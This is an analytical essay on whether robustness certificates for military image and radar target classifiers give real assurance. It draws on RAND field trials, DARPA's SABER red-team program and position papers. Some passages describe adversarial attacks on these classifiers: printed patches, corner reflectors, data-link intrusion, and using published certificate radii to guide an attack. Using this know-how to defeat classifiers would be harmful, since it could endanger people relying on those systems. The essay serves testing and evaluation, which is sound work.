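There is also evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the images where they are locally robust. If this holds for target chips, a failed certificate would be a useful reason to send a chip to an analyst, even when nobody is attacking. Testers could check this on chips from an unfamiliar scene by comparing the classifier's accuracy on those that pass certification with its accuracy on the rest. If it were right on 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, the certifier would be worth running just to select chips for review, although it still would not catch a good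 decoy.

### Norm robustness as a basis for other kinds

This premise combines a claim about methods with a claim about networks. The first is that tools built for norm balls also work on other sets, and the Airbus brightness tests and DeepG's rotation proofs support it.

The evidence is mixed on whether making a network robust to norm-bounded changes also helps it resist other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies that found such improvements, but Peng and colleagues found that training on norm-bounded attacks gave almost no improvement against simulated reflectors. Peng and colleagues did not use certified training, so their result doesn't settle the question, but testers should not assume that robustness carries over.

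Mangal and colleagues also use norms because nobody can define what it means for two images to show the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an opponent might fool both networks at once. This is a fair warning about perturbation sets learned from examples. The argument explains why researchers use norms, but it is not evidence that a norm ball resembles any change an army makes to a truck.

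### An end to attack and repair

Certification ends the cycle of attack and defense inside the perturbation set, because the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Training on known attacks lacks this advantage. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing US Air Force AI, a National Academies committee found that defenses designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones.

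The cycle of attack and defense continues for changes outside the certified set. An army that can't fool the classifier with small pixel changes can paint stripes on its trucks, and the other side then has to collect images of the striped trucks and retrain the classifier.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) treat this cycle as normal in war. They compare it to the Second World War contest over radio and radar, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They estimate that a software update can reach the field in hours, while training personnel takes weeks.

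Certificates can slow a force's reaction to new paint, because engineers have to recompute them after every retraining. If the force required a new certificate before every update, the proof could take longer than the update itself, and the old classifier would keep failing on the new paint in the meantime.

### The attacker that a certificate assumes

According to the RAND team, Gilmer and colleagues concluded in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that many of the attackers researchers imagine are unrealistic or contrived. As Mangal and colleagues describe the objection, norm-bounded attackers are too weak because real opponents need not keep their changes small. Norm-bounded attackers are also too strong, since they can set every pixel, which requires complete control of the classifier's input.

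In target recognition, a crew can easily exceed the certificate's limit with paint or reflectors, but only someone who has broken into the equipment between the sensor and the classifier can change individual pixels of the image.

Such an intrusion is possible. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, slides for a DARPA program that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses, maps eight points of attack. They include the feed that carries sensor data into storage and the feed to the running network. An intruder at either point might be able to make the small changes that a norm certificate covers, but would usually have easier options:

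| What the intruder controls | An easier attack | What a norm certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The data link from aircraft to ground station | Replace the tank with empty ground, or resend yesterday's image | Protection only if the change stays within the radius |
| The processor that runs the classifier | Overwrite the label or the network's weights | Nothing, because the proof assumes that the network runs unaltered |
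| The sensor's calibration settings | Shift or stretch all the pixel values | Protection against small shifts only |

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly concludes that, for someone who already has access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematically designed image changes.

An intruder might still prefer small changes to stay hidden. Analysts who spot-check the images will notice a tank replaced by grass but not a change of two gray levels. The RAND team acknowledges that an intruder could alter data subtly and remain in the network, although the same access would also allow more destructive attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will experiment with how stealthy attacks are, and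 gives hacking a sensor to corrupt its images as an example. A norm certificate is most relevant to an intruder who keeps changes small to avoid detection.

A message authentication code protects the data link more broadly than a norm certificate and takes less computation. The aircraft can compute this short code from each image and a secret key, and the ground station can recompute it on arrival. If anyone without the key has changed even one pixel, the codes will almost certainly not match. The check detects changes of any size, but it fails if the intruder controls the computer at either end. A norm certificate is therefore mainly a backup for small changes made before the aircraft computes the code or after the ground station checks it.

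The opponent also needs to know which changes will fool the network. The National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with the usual protections. But secrecy alone may not help much. The RAND team attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was 73% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the network itself, and to 18% when the attacker had to build a substitute without the network's design or training data. The committee also acknowledges that attacks designed on one model can work on another.

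### False assurance

Cullen, Montague and two colleagues (2025), who proved that a wrong label can have a certificate, argue in the same position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that certification may harm security. They worry that words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" lead people to expect more than the proofs provide. A buyer who believes that a model is immune to adversarial examples may see no need for other protections. They call this "security theater". Paul Montague works at DST Group, Australia's defense science agency.

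Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection helps, but they think the false confidence a certificate creates is likely to outweigh that benefit. They give no data on buyers who dropped other defenses after seeing a certificate, so this is a prediction about behavior.

Military buyers may misunderstand "certified" because the word already has another meaning for them. An airworthiness certificate covers a whole aircraft, while a local robustness certificate covers one image and its close neighbors. "Robust" causes similar confusion. The National Academies committee uses it for a component that meets mission requirements when its environment varies, including the weather and the background. A classifier can have a certificate for every test chip and still fail that standard when it snows.

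A certified radius is almost meaningless if the report doesn't state its norm. Cullen and colleagues derive how far a certificate in one norm protects against an attacker who works in another. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.031, because changing one pixel by slightly more than 8/255 already takes the image outside the certified set.

Products are also difficult to compare fairly. Cullen and colleagues point out that the annual verification competition compares methods based on bound propagation but not randomized smoothing or Lipschitz certificates. A tester choosing between a smoothed classifier and a Lipschitz network would have to compare them on target chips.

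### What certificates reveal to an attacker

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates help attackers. There are no adversarial examples within the certified radius of an image, so an attack program can use the radius to skip that region and take larger steps. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Keeping the radii secret gains little against an opponent who has captured a drone and extracted its network, because they can run a certifier themselves. Secrecy matters more against an opponent who can submit images and read the answers but can't copy the network. A system that returned a radius with each label would give that opponent extra information.

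A total such as "58% certified at 2/255" is much less useful for designing a digital attack than the radii of individual images, because it doesn't show which images are vulnerable. But it shows which changes the testers considered, and an opponent who reads that the proofs cover only small pixel changes has one more reason to build decoys. Testers can reasonably share totals with the users who need them and restrict access to the radii of individual images.

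### RAND's trials

The RAND team asked how practical it would be to hide a valuable vehicle from recognition software by attacking the software, and left decoys for later work. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods that don't target the software often work better.

For ordinary cameras, they filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters), with and without printed patches. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the field, the patches could stop a detector from outlining the Jeep correctly at about 100 feet (30 meters) but failed above roughly that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

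The study adds that even a patch that succeeded in 99% of video frames would let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames per second, that figure is correct if the patch's failures are spread evenly or randomly over time. But consecutive frames are nearly the same image, so the failures probably cluster. A vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for a second, which would make it harder to track than the study suggests.

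For radar, the team trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger scenes and simulated a one-foot corner reflector at the center of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision for finding and naming the vehicles was:

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the center of each vehicle | 32% |
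| The same, after retraining with reflectors | 56% |

The team concludes that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because the defender can retrain and because bright points attract attention. The point about attention is convincing, but retraining helps only if the opponent keeps placing reflectors where they were in the retraining data. Peng and colleagues' network, trained on simulated scatterers, still failed on more than half of the chips when an attack program placed three new scatterers.

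RAND's results weaken the case for certificates as well as the case for worrying about attacks. A proof against patches and reflectors prevents few errors if those attacks rarely work in the field. If opponents turn to cheaper methods such as nets and decoys, the resulting inputs fall outside the sets that existing certificates cover.

The team recommends combining several kinds of sensor but warns against a simple majority vote. It cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier path each time.

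A classifier with steadier labels might have helped in the Uber collision, and Mangal and colleagues expect robustness to bring this kind of system-wide benefit. Uber chose a simpler remedy, changing the software to keep an object's path when its label changes. According to US accident investigators, the updated system would have prevented the collision. Testers who find unstable labels should therefore check how the rest of the system uses them before asking for a more robust network.

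### US test policy

The Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, in January 2023. As the National Academies committee quotes it, the directive requires the Pentagon's operational test office to evaluate whether the weapons that office oversees have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The aim is sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failure are as low as possible.

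A certificate alone cannot meet the standard for operational testing, because it doesn't show how the classifier performs in realistic conditions or which actions an adversary will take. It is more useful in developmental testing, where engineers examine components before operational testers try the whole system. There, it can show that a classifier meets a stated requirement for robustness to small input changes.

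The committee lists certifiable robustness among the promising areas of research, but notes that the techniques have tended to work only in restricted cases, reduce performance and need a lot of computation. Its example of progress is a certified defense against patches, the case in which a proof can cover a large visible change. The committee recommends that the Air Force fund research on the trade-off between resilience and performance, but not that it require certificates before fielding a system.

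### SABER and AIQ

Testers most need evidence from attacks on real systems in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page says that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The lack of field demonstrations is not evidence that the attacks would fail.

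SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems the military could deploy within one to three years. The team can combine physical objects, adversarial image changes, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Bastian, who manages the program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that past work had focused too heavily on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. Most certification proofs have the same narrow focus because they begin with a finished image.

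The program has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it will try to make a drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. The team's knowledge of the model will range from full access to almost none.

DARPA scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

*P* is the target system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled to be comparable, and the θ weights add up to 1. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 5 meters per second to 2, so *P* = 0.4. If *T* = 0.5, *C* = 0.3 and the weights are equal, then R = 1/0.4 = 2.5. A cheaper or more damaging attack scores higher. (For the drone, Bastian's slides divide the failure rate by the success rate, which would give better attacks lower scores. They presumably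 mean the success rate under attack.)

A certified radius does not measure the time or money an attack would take, so it is useful to report these as well. An opponent might be able to make a change just outside the radius for ten dollars, or might need a captured drone and a year's work. A proof does rule out every successful attack within the set of changes it covers, which a red team cannot do by failing to find one in a week. Testers can therefore use a proof for that small set and a red team for the much larger range of attacks outside it.

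SABER will not test certificates directly, because DARPA has ruled out work on defenses. SABER's slides illustrate attacks that use a decoy and camouflage against an infrared target recognition system. Neither of its exercises is built around such a system, although the drone missions come closest.

No exercise results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. Kitware, a software company with another contract, is leading the work on physical attacks. DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If preparation began in February 2026, the ground vehicle exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of 2027.

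According to DARPA's *AIQ* page, a separate program, Artificial Intelligence Quantified, will test whether mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why it can do it. The page is mainly about generative AI, such as large language models, and the guarantees it describes must hold when someone rewords a question or uses the system in a new setting. A local robustness certificate gives no such guarantee. AIQ therefore shows that the Pentagon is interested in proofs, but not that it accepts existing certificates as evidence about target classifiers.

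### Two statements for a test report

Suppose testers run a classifier on 500 chips. On 290 of them, or 58%, it gives the correct label, and a sound certifier proves that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. The certificates support this statement:

*On 58% of the 500 test chips, the classifier gave the correct label, and no pixel change of up to 2/255 can alter that label.*

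They do not support this one:

*On 58% of enemy vehicles, the system will give the correct identification, and no attack of up to 2/255 can alter that identification.*

The statements differ in five places:

- "The 500 test chips" became "enemy vehicles". The testers chose the chips, and many may show the same few vehicles at one site. Even a random sample of what the classifier will meet would leave some sampling error.
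- "The classifier" became "the system". The system also includes the prescreener, which may miss the vehicle, and the person who reads the report, who may correct the label or misread it.
- "Gave" became "will give". The first is a record of a test. The second is a forecast, and it depends on the weather, the viewing angle and what the enemy does next.
- "Label" became "identification". The testers knew what was in each chip, so they could check the label. In the field, "launcher" may be a reasonable label for the image and still be the wrong identification, because the object is inflatable.
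- "Pixel change" became "attack". A pixel change has a size in units of 1/255. A net or a reflector has no such size until a sensor has imaged it, and the resulting change is usually much larger than 2/255.

The supported statement also needs a note identifying the exact version of the network, the certifier and its numerical precision, and any processing between the sensor and the chip. If the proofs came from randomized smoothing, the note should give the confidence level and the number of noisy copies, and "the classifier" in the statement should mean the majority vote. Users then know which later changes, such as retraining or a new contrast setting, require the testers to run the certifier again.
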